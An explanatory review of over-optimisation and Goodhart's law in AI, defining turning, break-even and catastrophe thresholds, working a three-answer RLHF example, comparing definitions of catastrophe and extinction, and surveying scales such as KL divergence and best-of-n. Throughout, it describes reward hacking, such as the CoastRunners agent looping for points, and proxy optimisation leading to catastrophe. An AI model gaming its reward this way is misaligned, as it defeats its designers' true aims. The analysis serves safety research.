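# Thresholds of over-optimisation: when pursuing a stated goal becomes harmful or catastrophic

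## The three thresholds and the claims made about them

Over-optimisation is the pursuit of a stated goal beyond the point where more effort helps. It happens in schools that teach to a test and in companies that manage to a quarterly target. It is also a central topic in AI safety, because machine-learning systems are trained by optimising a score, and they can optimise it very strongly. The stated goal is nearly always close to what people want but not identical to it, so pursuing it modestly tends to help, while pursuing it harder can cancel the benefit. Some researchers argue that a powerful enough system pursuing almost any stated goal would cause human extinction.

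*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) repeats the usual example, in which an AI agent playing the boat-racing video game CoastRunners learned to loop endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards, and never finished the race. The true objective is what the designers wanted, a boat that races well. The goal specification is the objective as it reaches the optimiser, whether in code, data or words. Here it was a coded instruction to earn points. The proxy reward is the number that the agent maximised, in this case its points total. The specification and the proxy reward differ whenever the specification is not itself a number. Human judgements, for instance, must first be converted into a score.

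*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) expresses the same distinction as two functions, a true reward and a proxy reward, which each assign a number to every outcome. The agent picks the behaviour with the highest expected proxy reward, while the designer cares about the expected true reward. The paper's proxy might be a count of the software tests a program passes, or a neural network fitted to people's choices between pairs of outcomes.

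Goodhart's law is the name for what goes wrong. In 1975, Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once policymakers use it to control things. Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark into its best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025).

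Several mechanisms go under this one name. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

- Regressional: anyone who selects on a noisy measure also selects for the noise.
- Extremal: very high scores turn up in unusual conditions, where the old relation between measure and goal may not hold.
- Causal: acting on the measure breaks the link that made it informative, as when a teacher simply changes the grades.
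- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, exploit the measure. In the (perhaps legendary) colonial Indian story, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

A measure can stop being informative without anything getting worse. If the proxy equals the true value plus normally distributed noise, selecting harder on the proxy keeps raising the expected true value, but by less than the scores suggest. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove a sharper result for the case where the true value and the error are both normally distributed and the true value has the larger variance. As selection tightens, the correlation between proxy and true value among the highest-scoring cases falls to zero, while their average true value rises without limit. Goodhart's law contains a threshold only on the stronger reading in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024),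 which predicts that past some critical point, further optimisation of an imperfect proxy lowers performance on the true objective.

### Three points on one curve

The computer scientist Vojtech Kovarik, who wrote the sequence of posts *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, asks where three thresholds lie for a given goal specification: the amount of optimisation beyond which more is undesirable, the amount beyond which no optimisation at all would have been better, and the amount at which humanity goes extinct.

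The three thresholds can be pictured on a curve that plots true value against optimisation pressure (how hard the system pursues the proxy). The turning point is the top of the curve. The break-even point is where the curve falls back to its starting level. The catastrophe point is where the outcome becomes catastrophic under some stated definition. Kovarik defines catastrophe as extinction, meaning that literally everyone dies. The turning point and the break-even point need separate names because a system between them is over-optimised but still worth having.

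"No optimisation at all" can mean deploying no agent, or deploying a model that hasn't been optimised for the proxy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the first as its baseline, so performance is beneficial if people get more value than they would with no agent deployed, and detrimental if they get less. For a chatbot, the second baseline, called the base policy, is often more natural, and the worked example below uses it.

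A curve may not have all three points. If the proxy's errors are harmless, true value may keep rising however much the proxy is optimised. If the proxy is bad enough, true value falls from the start, so the turning point is at zero optimisation.

### A worked example with three answers

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses an example small enough to compute by hand. He imagines a language model that can give three answers to a prompt. The base policy gives the first and second answers with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02. Their true values, here the chance that each answer is acceptable, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4.

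The proxy reward is 60 per cent true value and 40 per cent a spurious feature that happened to earn credit in the training data. The answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on the spurious feature. The first answer's proxy reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the same calculation gives 0.48 for the second and 0.64 for the third. The third answer is the worst, but it has the highest proxy reward by 0.02. The base policy almost never produces it.

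Now optimise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots towards what people prefer, raises the expected proxy reward while charging a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The best policy under such a penalty has a known form. It multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(λ × proxy reward) and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

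new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(λ × proxy reward) ÷ (sum of the same product over all answers)

Here λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the base policy is unchanged, and as λ grows the policy converges on the answer with the highest proxy reward. Gans uses λ for the strength of the penalty, so his λ is the reciprocal of this one. He calculates the true value at both ends, 0.743 at λ = 0 and 0.4 in the limit as λ grows. The rows in between are new calculations from his numbers.

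| λ | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 29 | 91.7% | 1.6% | 6.7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 60 | 88.0% | under 0.1% | 11.9% | 0.622 | 0.840 |
| 121 | 68.5% | under 0.1% | 31.5% | 0.626 | 0.743 |
| 200 | 31.0% | under 0.1% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
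| 400 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.640 | 0.404 |

The turning point is at λ ≈ 29 and the break-even point is at λ ≈ 121. The second answer trails the first by 0.14 in proxy reward, so its share relative to the first shrinks as exp(−0.14λ). The third answer leads the first by only 0.02, so its relative share grows as exp(0.02λ), seven times more slowly and from a tiny base. Early optimisation therefore mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. By λ ≈ 29 hardly any mediocre answers are left, and further optimisation mostly replaces good answers with bad ones.

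For this kind of reweighting, the slope of the true-value curve at any λ equals the covariance between true value and proxy reward under the probabilities at that λ. The covariance is positive when answers with higher proxy rewards tend to be better, and the curve turns exactly where it reaches zero. At λ = 0 the correlation between the two is 0.88, so anyone who checked the proxy against a sample from the base policy would think it excellent. The average proxy reward doesn't reveal the turning point either, because it rises in every row of the table. Between λ = 29 and λ = 400 it gains 0.02 while the true value loses 0.46.

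At the break-even point, the second answer's share is close to zero, so the average true value is 0.9 minus 0.5 times the third answer's share. This equals 0.743 when the third answer's share is 0.314. The ratio of the third answer's share to the first's is then 0.458. That ratio starts at 0.02/0.49, or 0.041, and grows as exp(0.02λ), so it has grown 11.2-fold when λ = ln(11.2)/0.02 ≈ 121.

The example has no catastrophe point because its worst outcome is an answer that is acceptable four times in ten, which is not catastrophic. Its turning point and break-even point depend on a small difference in proxy reward. If the third answer's proxy reward were 0.61 instead of 0.64, the best answer would have the highest score, the true value would rise steadily towards 0.9, and both points would disappear.

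### From one goal to nearly every goal

Each threshold so far applies to a single goal specification, but the argument about AI and extinction concerns all or nearly all specifications. Kovarik calls the general idea Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and distinguishes three kinds of claim that people tend to conflate.

The weak version is the claim that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction. The uniform version is the claim that beyond a certain level of optimisation, pursuing virtually any goal specification results in extinction. They sound alike. Written out, with G for a goal specification that meets some set of conditions and O for an amount of optimisation, they differ in the order of the quantifiers:

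- Weak: for every G there is an O such that optimising G with O leads to extinction.
- Uniform: there is an O such that for every G, optimising G with O leads to extinction.

In the weak version the dangerous amount may depend on the goal. In the uniform version one amount has to serve for all of them. (Majka and El-Mhamdi also speak of a "weak" Goodhart's law, in an unrelated sense: a goal whose average stays below its maximum however hard anyone optimises the proxy.)

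If the break-even point stands in for extinction, the three-answer example shows how the weak version can hold while the uniform one fails. When only the third answer's lead over the first in proxy reward changes, the break-even point is 121 for Gans's lead of 0.02, 242 for a lead of 0.01 and about 2,417 for a lead of 0.001. For any positive lead, some amount of optimisation leaves people worse off than they began, so the weak version holds. But no single amount is harmful for every lead, because for any λ, a small enough lead has a break-even point beyond it.

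This failure depends on the lead being able to get arbitrarily small. If the family contains only the leads 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001, then all three have reached break-even by λ = 2,417, and any larger λ is harmful for all of them. Kovarik makes the general point about extinction. If each goal has a smallest fatal amount of optimisation, and the largest of these amounts is finite, then that largest amount is the single one the uniform version requires, so the weak version implies the uniform one. This step also assumes that a goal which is fatal at one level of optimisation stays fatal at every higher level.

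The implication is valid but of little use to a developer, because the maximum is set by whichever goal on the list can be pursued furthest before it becomes harmful. In the family of three, someone who knew only the figure of 2,417 would not know that a system with a lead of 0.02 starts doing net harm at 121, a twentieth of that amount. In practice, a developer needs to know the smallest dangerous amount for the goal that people have actually given, and neither the weak nor the uniform version provides it.

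Recent theory also allows for a rise followed by a fall, but it doesn't establish where the fall begins. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, gives conditions under which virtually any objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. This theorem describes the far end of the curve, because its agent maximises the proxy completely. A companion theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, describes the near end. However little information about the true reward the designer passes on, some proxy and some positive λ together beat the baseline, though this may not hold for the proxy a designer actually has.

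### Exceptions, and why the weak version need not be alarming

Kovarik allows two exceptions to "virtually any". The first is a trivial goal, which is of little use because it gives a system no reason to do much. Examples are "take the shut-down action now" and a goal on which every sequence of actions is equally good. The second is a perfect specification. He expects that people could write down human values exactly, including their quirks and inconsistencies, though the effort might be prohibitive. A system optimising that specification would have no gap between it and human values to exploit.

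Goals built on rules or virtues are a less settled case. Kovarik suggests that a system following a rule may not be well described as optimising anything, in which case the idea of pursuing its goal to the extreme might not apply. But *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024), the formal paper that accompanies his posts, counts a duty-based commitment as a goal like any other, provided that it ranks the available actions and a system can optimise it. Whether rule-following is an exception therefore depends on how a system follows its rules.

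Even with the exceptions agreed, a person can accept the weak version and still think AI poses no real danger of extinction. The simplest reason is that the fatal amount of optimisation may be unreachable. If nothing could push the three-answer model beyond λ = 30, for example, it would never reach its break-even point at 121. People might also choose goals that do not call for unlimited optimisation, or notice trouble early enough to correct the specification. Kovarik and colleagues therefore intend the weak version as a conservative claim that even people sceptical of AI risk can accept. They take no position on whether it is true.

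Proponents and sceptics who both accept the weak version still disagree about quantities. Kovarik uses the term "quantitative version of Goodhart's law" for any claim that relates a goal specification, an amount of optimisation and the desirability of the result. Gans's example shows the difference between the weak and quantitative versions. Gans proves that the optimised model does worse than the base policy if the penalty is weak enough, which establishes that a break-even point exists, and the figure of 121 gives its location.

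Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can find the breaking point of a real system in advance. They argue that whether strong optimisation ends well depends on how often the proxy is wrong by an extreme amount. A developer would need the true objective in mathematical form to know this, and nobody has it. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, since developers cannot count on finding the breaking point before they cross it.

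Their argument against deriving the point from a formula is convincing, but it is weaker as an argument against estimating the point, because people can often judge an outcome that they could not have defined beforehand. In the three-answer case, a judge who read fifty answers from the base policy would see the bad one about once on average, and could mark it down. Rare failures are much harder to catch. Suppose the base policy produced the bad answer once in a billion draws and otherwise split evenly between the other two. A sample of practical size would almost certainly miss it. The bad answer would be twenty million times rarer than in Gans's version, yet the break-even point would only move from about 121 to about 959, because the optimiser increases the odds of that answer exponentially.

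## Defining harm and catastrophe

The three thresholds need different amounts of definition. To find the turning point, a developer only has to know whether a little more optimisation raises or lowers true value, and doesn't have to decide what counts as zero. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the practical sign is that the proxy score rises from one training step to the next while an independent assessment of the task falls. The break-even point does need a zero, because "worse than not optimising" means worse than some particular alternative. The catastrophe point also needs a unit to measure how much worse the outcome is. A robot that knocks over a vase, an example from Marklund and colleagues, leaves people worse off than they would have been without it, but nobody would call that a catastrophe.

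### Choosing a reference value

Theoretical work on reinforcement learning usually measures a policy by its regret, which is the gap between the value it achieves and the best value any policy could achieve. In the three-answer example the best possible value is 0.9, so regret is 0.157 for the base policy, 0.038 at the turning point and 0.157 again at the break-even point. Minimising regret therefore finds the turning point. But regret alone doesn't show whether a policy is better or worse than the base policy. In this example, a regret of 0.1 means a value of 0.8, which is an improvement on the base policy's 0.743 but would be a loss if the base policy were worth 0.85.

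An experiment in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows the difference. A policy set lockdown restrictions in a simulated COVID-19 pandemic, and the proxy reward left out the political cost of some decisions. A policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, one trained on the proxy with a KL penalty scored −12.20, and one trained on the proxy with no penalty scored −29.57. The two proxy-trained policies fell about 10 and 27 points short of the first. But the base policy scored −12.26, so compared with that baseline, the penalised policy did no harm and the unpenalised one did a lot.

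The best achievable value can also be hard to find. In a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, the same researchers trained a policy on the true reward to serve as an upper bound. It scored 8.54, but one of their penalised proxy policies scored higher, at 9.17.

Karwowski and colleagues rescale true reward so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, which makes very different tasks comparable. But the worst possible policy is the one a capable and malicious agent would choose, whereas Marklund and colleagues point out that the main fear about misaligned AI is of damage done as a by-product, much as people clear a rainforest with no wish to hurt the animals in it. The rescaled measure can therefore make such damage look like a middling result. If the best future is worth 100, a ruined civilisation 0, and a world designed to torment people −100, ruin scores 0.5.

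Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and the policy optimised for that proxy must earn less true reward than the base policy did. This threshold is a break-even point, below which the designer might have done better to keep the base policy. The definition does not distinguish a policy slightly below the threshold from one far below it. A result below a good base policy may also still be worth having. At λ = 200, the three-answer model gives an acceptable answer 55.5 per cent of the time, down from 74.3 per cent before optimisation, but people with no other source of answers might still be glad of it.

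The remaining candidate is the value people would get if nobody deployed an agent. This differs from the value of the world as it stands, because the world would change even without an agent. It can also differ from the value of deploying an agent that does nothing, since an idle agent may take the place of someone who would have acted.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares several such baselines as penalties during training. An agent penalised for any departure from the starting state learns to interfere with changes that would have happened without it. An agent penalised for any departure from what would have happened if it had done nothing can learn to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back. A baseline used only to judge results creates neither incentive. However, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers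 to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) raises a problem that applies to judging results too, which is that doing nothing is not always safe, for example when a self-driving car stops steering on a motorway.

The same choice arises in the philosophy of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) says, roughly, that an event causes harm when it makes the outcome worse than some default. In one of its examples, a diagnostic system that is more accurate overall than human doctors misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that the fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues think it is a merit of their definition that it allows such disagreement, and *Counterfactual harm* (2022)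 also makes the default action or policy part of any question about harm. A system therefore has no single break-even point until someone specifies the alternative. A company comparing a new model with its last one, and a patient comparing it with a doctor, can correctly place the point at different amounts of optimisation.

### Baseline value and orthogonal value

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues supply the missing unit by adding a second reference value. In their model, a trajectory is a sequence of states of the world. Each state has a reward based on the designer's preferences, and a trajectory's value is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

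They treat the true reward function as uncertain. A designer who has not yet spent the effort of writing down their preferences doesn't know which piece of code would express them. All values in the definition are averages over this uncertainty, and over uncertainty about the present state of the world and how it behaves. The two reference values are:

- Baseline value: the expected value of the trajectory that starts from the present state if nobody deploys an agent. Human activity continues along it.
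- Orthogonal value: the expected value of a random trajectory that is statistically independent of the true reward function and comes from the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest program can compute.

For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In other words, V lies at least a fraction η of the way down from the baseline to the orthogonal value. The threshold is the baseline, or break-even point, at η = 0 and the orthogonal value at η = 1. The definition does not single out one η as the true mark of catastrophe, so each η gives its own catastrophe point. If true value falls steadily as optimisation increases, the point for η = 0.9 comes later than the point for η = 0.5.

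The two values differ because the present world fits what people want. People have improved the world and will continue to do so. Evolution has also adapted them to it; for example, they need oxygen and live on a planet that has it. An orthogonal trajectory lacks this fit, and an agent whose performance drops to that level has in effect undone that fit.

The paper's worked example represents the state as a position on a 48-by-48 grid that wraps around at the edges. One cell is the best and another is the worst, and each is equally likely to be anywhere on the grid. Reward is close to 1 near the best cell, close to −1 near the worst, and close to 0 far from both. Past human effort has brought the state to within about ten cells of the best one. If nobody deploys an agent, people keep improving the state, which moves one cell closer to the best cell with probability 0.8 at each step and otherwise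 stays where it is. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

Staying in the starting cell forever would be worth about 4.1, and continued human progress adds about 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8. The orthogonal value, which is the average for a trajectory chosen without regard to the designer's wishes, is exactly 0 because any given cell is as likely to be near the worst place as near the best. The η-catastrophic line is therefore (1 − η) × 7.8, which is 3.9 for η = 0.5 and 0.78 for η = 0.9.

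With these numbers, an agent that always stayed put would score 4.1. It would do no harm relative to the starting state, but it would forfeit 3.7 of the baseline's 7.8. That makes it 0.47-catastrophic, just short of the 0.5 threshold, though the paper doesn't point this out. The parameters are only illustrative, but whatever their values, the definition puts progress that never happens on the same scale as achievements that an agent destroys, and people may well want to tell the two apart.

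A walk across a grid is too trivial to show that the drop is a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues argue this with an example from Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. A designer has a particular city in mind, and a human player has spent a long time building towards it. Each of the world's billion cells can hold any of 440 kinds of block, so the world has 440 to the power of a billion possible states. The uniform distribution, which makes all these states equally likely, is so simple that the expression for each state's probability takes 12 symbols in the programming language Python. Almost none of the states contain buildings or parks worth having, so a trajectory drawn from this distribution loses the city.

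Another distribution of 12 symbols or fewer could keep the city only if it gave high probability to worlds containing what the designer wants, so it would have to describe some of those things. Doing that in 12 symbols seems very unlikely, so the simplest distribution almost certainly wipes out what the player built. Orthogonal value is also well above the worst case, because the worst case takes many symbols to describe too. If the designer has a phobia of spiders, for example, the worst case is a city in which every building looks like a giant spider.

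The argument is informal, but it applies fairly well to the real world. A trajectory unrelated to human preferences would not particularly tend to keep the air breathable, so an outcome at orthogonal value on Earth would very probably include human extinction.

### Three tests of the definition

The shortest program depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues expect all common languages to lead to the same conclusion about Minecraft, and they prove a supporting result, an upper bound on the probability that a sample from a distribution falls in a given set of states. The bound is low when few programs produce members of the set, and it rises exponentially with the length of the distribution's description. A simple distribution therefore cannot concentrate on states that programs rarely produce.

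But which things are rare also depends on the language. Somebody could construct a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Orthogonal value could then exceed baseline value, and the definition would stop making sense. Marklund and colleagues call such languages pathological, and leave open why very simple states in ordinary languages are so seldom desirable. This seems a minor worry for Minecraft. The larger difficulty is that nobody can list the possible states of the real world, or therefore calculate its orthogonal value.

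The definition also works only if the future without the agent is good. If the gridworld without the agent had a 40 per cent chance of some other disaster that left everything worth 0, the baseline would fall from 7.8 to 4.68 and the 0.5-catastrophic line from 3.9 to 2.34. An agent that delivers a value of 3 would then no longer count as 0.5-catastrophic, although it leaves the same world behind. If the alternative were worse still, the baseline could fall below the orthogonal value, and the definition would have no meaning.

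This sensitivity is reasonable when deciding whether to deploy a system, since a worse alternative justifies more risk. It fits less well with how people ordinarily judge responsibility. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp when a rebel group was about to kill everyone in it. The refugees are no worse off than they would have been without the drone, but most people would say that the drone harmed them. Competition between AI developers raises a similar problem. A company that expects a rival to release a dangerous system if it holds back can claim a low baseline and therefore a lenient standard.

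The third weakness is that performance here is an average, which can look good despite a small chance of extinction. Suppose the baseline future is worth 100, and extinction and the orthogonal value are both 0. An agent that has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise leaves the future unchanged is 0.01-catastrophic, the same score as one that is certain to destroy 1 per cent of the future's value. If success would instead raise the value of the future to 150, an agent with a 30 per cent chance of causing extinction would average 0.7 × 150 = 105 and count as beneficial. The chance of extinction would have to reach two-thirds before the agent reached the 0.5 threshold.

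Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that they measure expected value, and someone who maximises expected value would accept these verdicts. Others could apply the same threshold to individual outcomes and ask how likely the agent is to produce one below it.

### Extinction as the criterion

Kovarik's criterion, that literally everyone dies, avoids most of these difficulties because it requires no scale of value, no shortest program and no estimate of how the future would otherwise have gone. People can also agree on whether an outcome meets it while disagreeing about how bad that outcome is. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the badness of early extinction depends on contested views about the value of future lives, the weight of suffering, and the harm that humans do to other species.

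Defining catastrophe as extinction leaves out other outcomes that many people would consider about as bad. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, makes escape impossible, and lasts for thousands of years until a volcanic eruption kills everyone. Under the extinction criterion, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the takeover did most of the damage. Greaves adds the case of a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation.

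"Extinction" needs careful definition because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and its replacement by equally intelligent and sentient descendants might not be a loss. Greaves's best extinction-based definition is therefore the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. This is more defensible than Kovarik's definition but harder to apply, because an AI that killed everyone might count as such life.

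Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves takes this as a fraction of the value of humanity's future, measured as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The resulting definition is close in form to the η-catastrophic rule, but uses painless extinction in place of orthogonal value. Unlike orthogonal value, this baseline doesn't depend on a programming language, but it requires a judgement about how bad extinction would be. It also has the same problem with averages whenever the value in question is an expected one. If catastrophe is instead defined by the value actually lost, nobody could be sure after a totalitarian takeover that a catastrophe had occurred, because the regime might still fall.

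Switching from averages to the chance of extinction can also change the order of the thresholds. If true value varies smoothly with optimisation and catastrophe means an average well below the baseline, the turning point comes first, then the break-even point, then the catastrophe point. Suppose instead that a developer will accept at most a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and that this limit sets the catastrophe point. Stronger optimisation raises the value of success from 120 to 150 and the chance of extinction from 1 to 10 per cent. If extinction counts as zero, the average rises from 118.8 to 135. The system has then passed the catastrophe point before reaching its turning point, so a developer who planned to stop when the average began to fall would stop too late.

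### What the literature's terms mean

Papers on over-optimisation use strong words for quite different thresholds. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses its title phrase for cases where the proxy reward grows without limit while true value ends up no higher than the base policy's. The optimisation is wasted in these cases, but it need not leave people worse off than before.

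In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law "strong" when over-optimising the measure harms the goal. Formally, this means the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. The harm is relative to a less optimised result, so a strong Goodhart effect can still leave people better off than no optimisation would. In one of their examples, the goal rises, falls sharply, then settles back at its value without optimisation. Kwa and colleagues call this end state catastrophic.

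In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call an agent's value function η-catastrophic if optimising it ever harder is certain to bring expected human value down to η or below. Their η is a fixed level of value, so a smaller η is worse, whereas for Marklund and colleagues a larger η is worse. Cross and colleagues use "catastrophic" without the η only for a fall to the lowest value available, however mild that is. The proxy in the three-answer example is therefore catastrophic by their definition, because unlimited optimisation leads to the worst of the three answers, even though that answer is acceptable four times in ten.

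Marklund and colleagues have also changed their terms. Their earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, sets a "safety threshold" between the value of an uninformed policy and the value of fully optimising a reward function unrelated to human preferences.

| Term | Used by | Meaning | Corresponding threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Goodhart | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Further optimisation is useless but harmless | None: the curve levels off |
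| Strong Goodhart | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Further optimisation actively harms the goal | Past the turning point |
| Normalised drop height | Karwowski and colleagues | Loss of true reward from its peak to the end of optimisation, where the worst policy scores 0 and the best 1 | Size of the fall after the turning point |
| Catastrophic Goodhart | Kwa and colleagues | True value ends no higher than the base policy's | Break-even point, measured from the base policy |
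| Reward hacking | Laidlaw and colleagues | The optimised policy does worse than the base policy | Past the break-even point, measured from the base policy |
| Detrimental | Marklund and colleagues | People get less value than with no agent | Past the break-even point, measured from no agent |
| η-catastrophic | Marklund and colleagues | Value has fallen at least a fraction η of the way from baseline to orthogonal value | Catastrophe point, one for each η above 0 |
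| Below the safety threshold | Marklund and colleagues | Value is below a chosen line between the two earlier reference values | Past the catastrophe point |
| η-catastrophic | Cross and colleagues | Unlimited optimisation takes human value to a fixed level η or lower | Any of the three, depending on η |
| Catastrophic | Cross and colleagues | Unlimited optimisation takes human value to its minimum | The lowest value available, which may be mild |
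| Extinction-level Goodhart | Kovarik | Everyone dies | Catastrophe point, defined as extinction |

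## Measuring how much optimisation has been applied

Harm and catastrophe correspond to heights on the true-value curve. Measuring how much optimisation takes a system to either height also requires a scale for the horizontal axis. The λ used in the three-answer example is easy to calculate with, but its value depends on the units of the reward. If Gans had scored the answers out of 10 instead of out of 1, the policies would be the same, but the turning point would move from λ ≈ 29 to λ ≈ 2.9. Researchers use several other scales, and converting a threshold from one to another is harder than it looks.

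### Distance from the base policy

The usual scale for language models is the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the base policy:

KL = sum over all answers of: new probability × ln(new probability ÷ base probability)

KL divergence calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, interpret KL as the amount of evidence an observer watching the actions could expect to gather that the new policy chose them and not the base policy. If the base policy does something with probability p, making it certain requires a KL of at least ln(1/p) nats. Ten nats are therefore enough to make a 1-in-22,000 behaviour happen every time.

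In the three-answer example, the turning point is at 0.60 nats and the break-even point at 1.10. The maximum is ln(50), or 3.91 nats, which the model reaches when it always gives the third answer.

KL doesn't depend on the units of the reward, and a developer can estimate it by sampling answers from the trained model and comparing the probabilities that the trained and base policies give them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, reports that researchers watch KL closely during training, partly because a very large value can point to a bug. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward's tails under the base policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's, its average can rise by at most σ√(2 × KL), where σ measures the reward's spread. This limit holds for any training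 algorithm. With heavier tails it no longer applies, and the proxy reward can be extreme even when KL is small.

### The number of answers drawn

In best-of-n, the obvious measure is n itself. It is easy to count, and only the ranking of the answers affects the result, so rescaling the proxy reward changes nothing. Researchers usually convert n to KL with a formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.19 nats at n = 2, 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. Growth is slow because each doubling of a large n adds only about 0.69 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed n = 60,000 to reach 10 nats in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

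We can derive the formula by replacing each answer's score with its rank u, the share of the base policy's answers that score lower. If there are no ties and no single answer has a noticeable probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for one draw, and the highest of n draws has density n × u^(n−1). The uniform density is 1, so KL is the average of ln(n × u^(n−1)) over winning answers, which equals ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u for winning answers is −1/n, so KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

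Many papers treated this formula as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the model has two equally likely answers. Always giving the better one puts it 0.69 nats from the base policy, and increasing n cannot move it any further, but the formula grows without limit. They also prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. At n = 1,000, a δ of one in a billion keeps the error below 0.002 nats. Long answers can easily be that improbable, unlike answers to a multiple-choice question.

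According to Mroueh, the formula is exact if there are infinitely many possible answers, no two answers have the same score, and the distribution of scores has no jumps or gaps. A language model with a maximum answer length has finitely many possible answers, so the formula always overstates its KL, though often by a negligible amount.

The formula overstates the distance by a large margin in the three-answer example. Best-of-n returns the third answer whenever it appears among the n draws, and the second only when every draw is the second. True value peaks at 0.844 when n = 4 and first falls below the base policy's 0.743 when n = 19. The formula gives distances of 0.64 and 2.00 nats at these points, but the actual distances are 0.47 and 1.11 nats.

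### How rare an equally good outcome would be

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a scale that doesn't require a trained model. The score is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the optimiser's preferences, as the one it achieved. If one in a million outcomes is at least as good, the score is about 20 bits.

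The result depends on whose preferences are used to rank the answers. In the three-answer example, with probabilities taken from the base policy, the third answer scores 5.6 bits when the answers are ranked by proxy reward. It scores 0 bits when they are ranked by true value, because every answer is then at least as good as the third.

Some recent work models optimisation in a similar way. Kwa and colleagues consider an optimiser that accepts only outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a cutoff. Maier and colleagues represent stronger pressure by a top share α that shrinks towards zero, though they apply it to the possible parameters of a trained system, not to its answers. Keeping only the top share α of a distribution moves it exactly ln(1/α) nats, so a cutoff at the top thousandth is 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits.

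Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that his measure leaves out the number of trials and depends heavily on the size of the space of outcomes. One pointed out that a system which climbs a single hill can score the same as one which finds the highest peak among many. A later commenter distinguished power, which an observer can judge from results alone, from effort or pressure, which depends on how the system searches. The forum thread *How to measure optimisation power* asked whether an agreed measure existed. One participant dismissed Yudkowsky's as impractical and preferred a test of machine intelligence by the AI researcher Shane Legg, while another argued that Yudkowsky's measure already implicitly included the computing resources used. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact values for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

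### Penalties, training steps and model size

A developer can also measure optimisation by the settings of the training run. Karwowski and colleagues define optimisation pressure as e^(−α), which runs from 0 to 1, where α is the strength of a regularising term that keeps the policy from committing fully to the highest-scoring actions. They test two versions of this regularisation, one that adds a bonus for randomness and one that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(action's value/α). The same α can produce different policies in the two versions, so they check that their main results hold in both.

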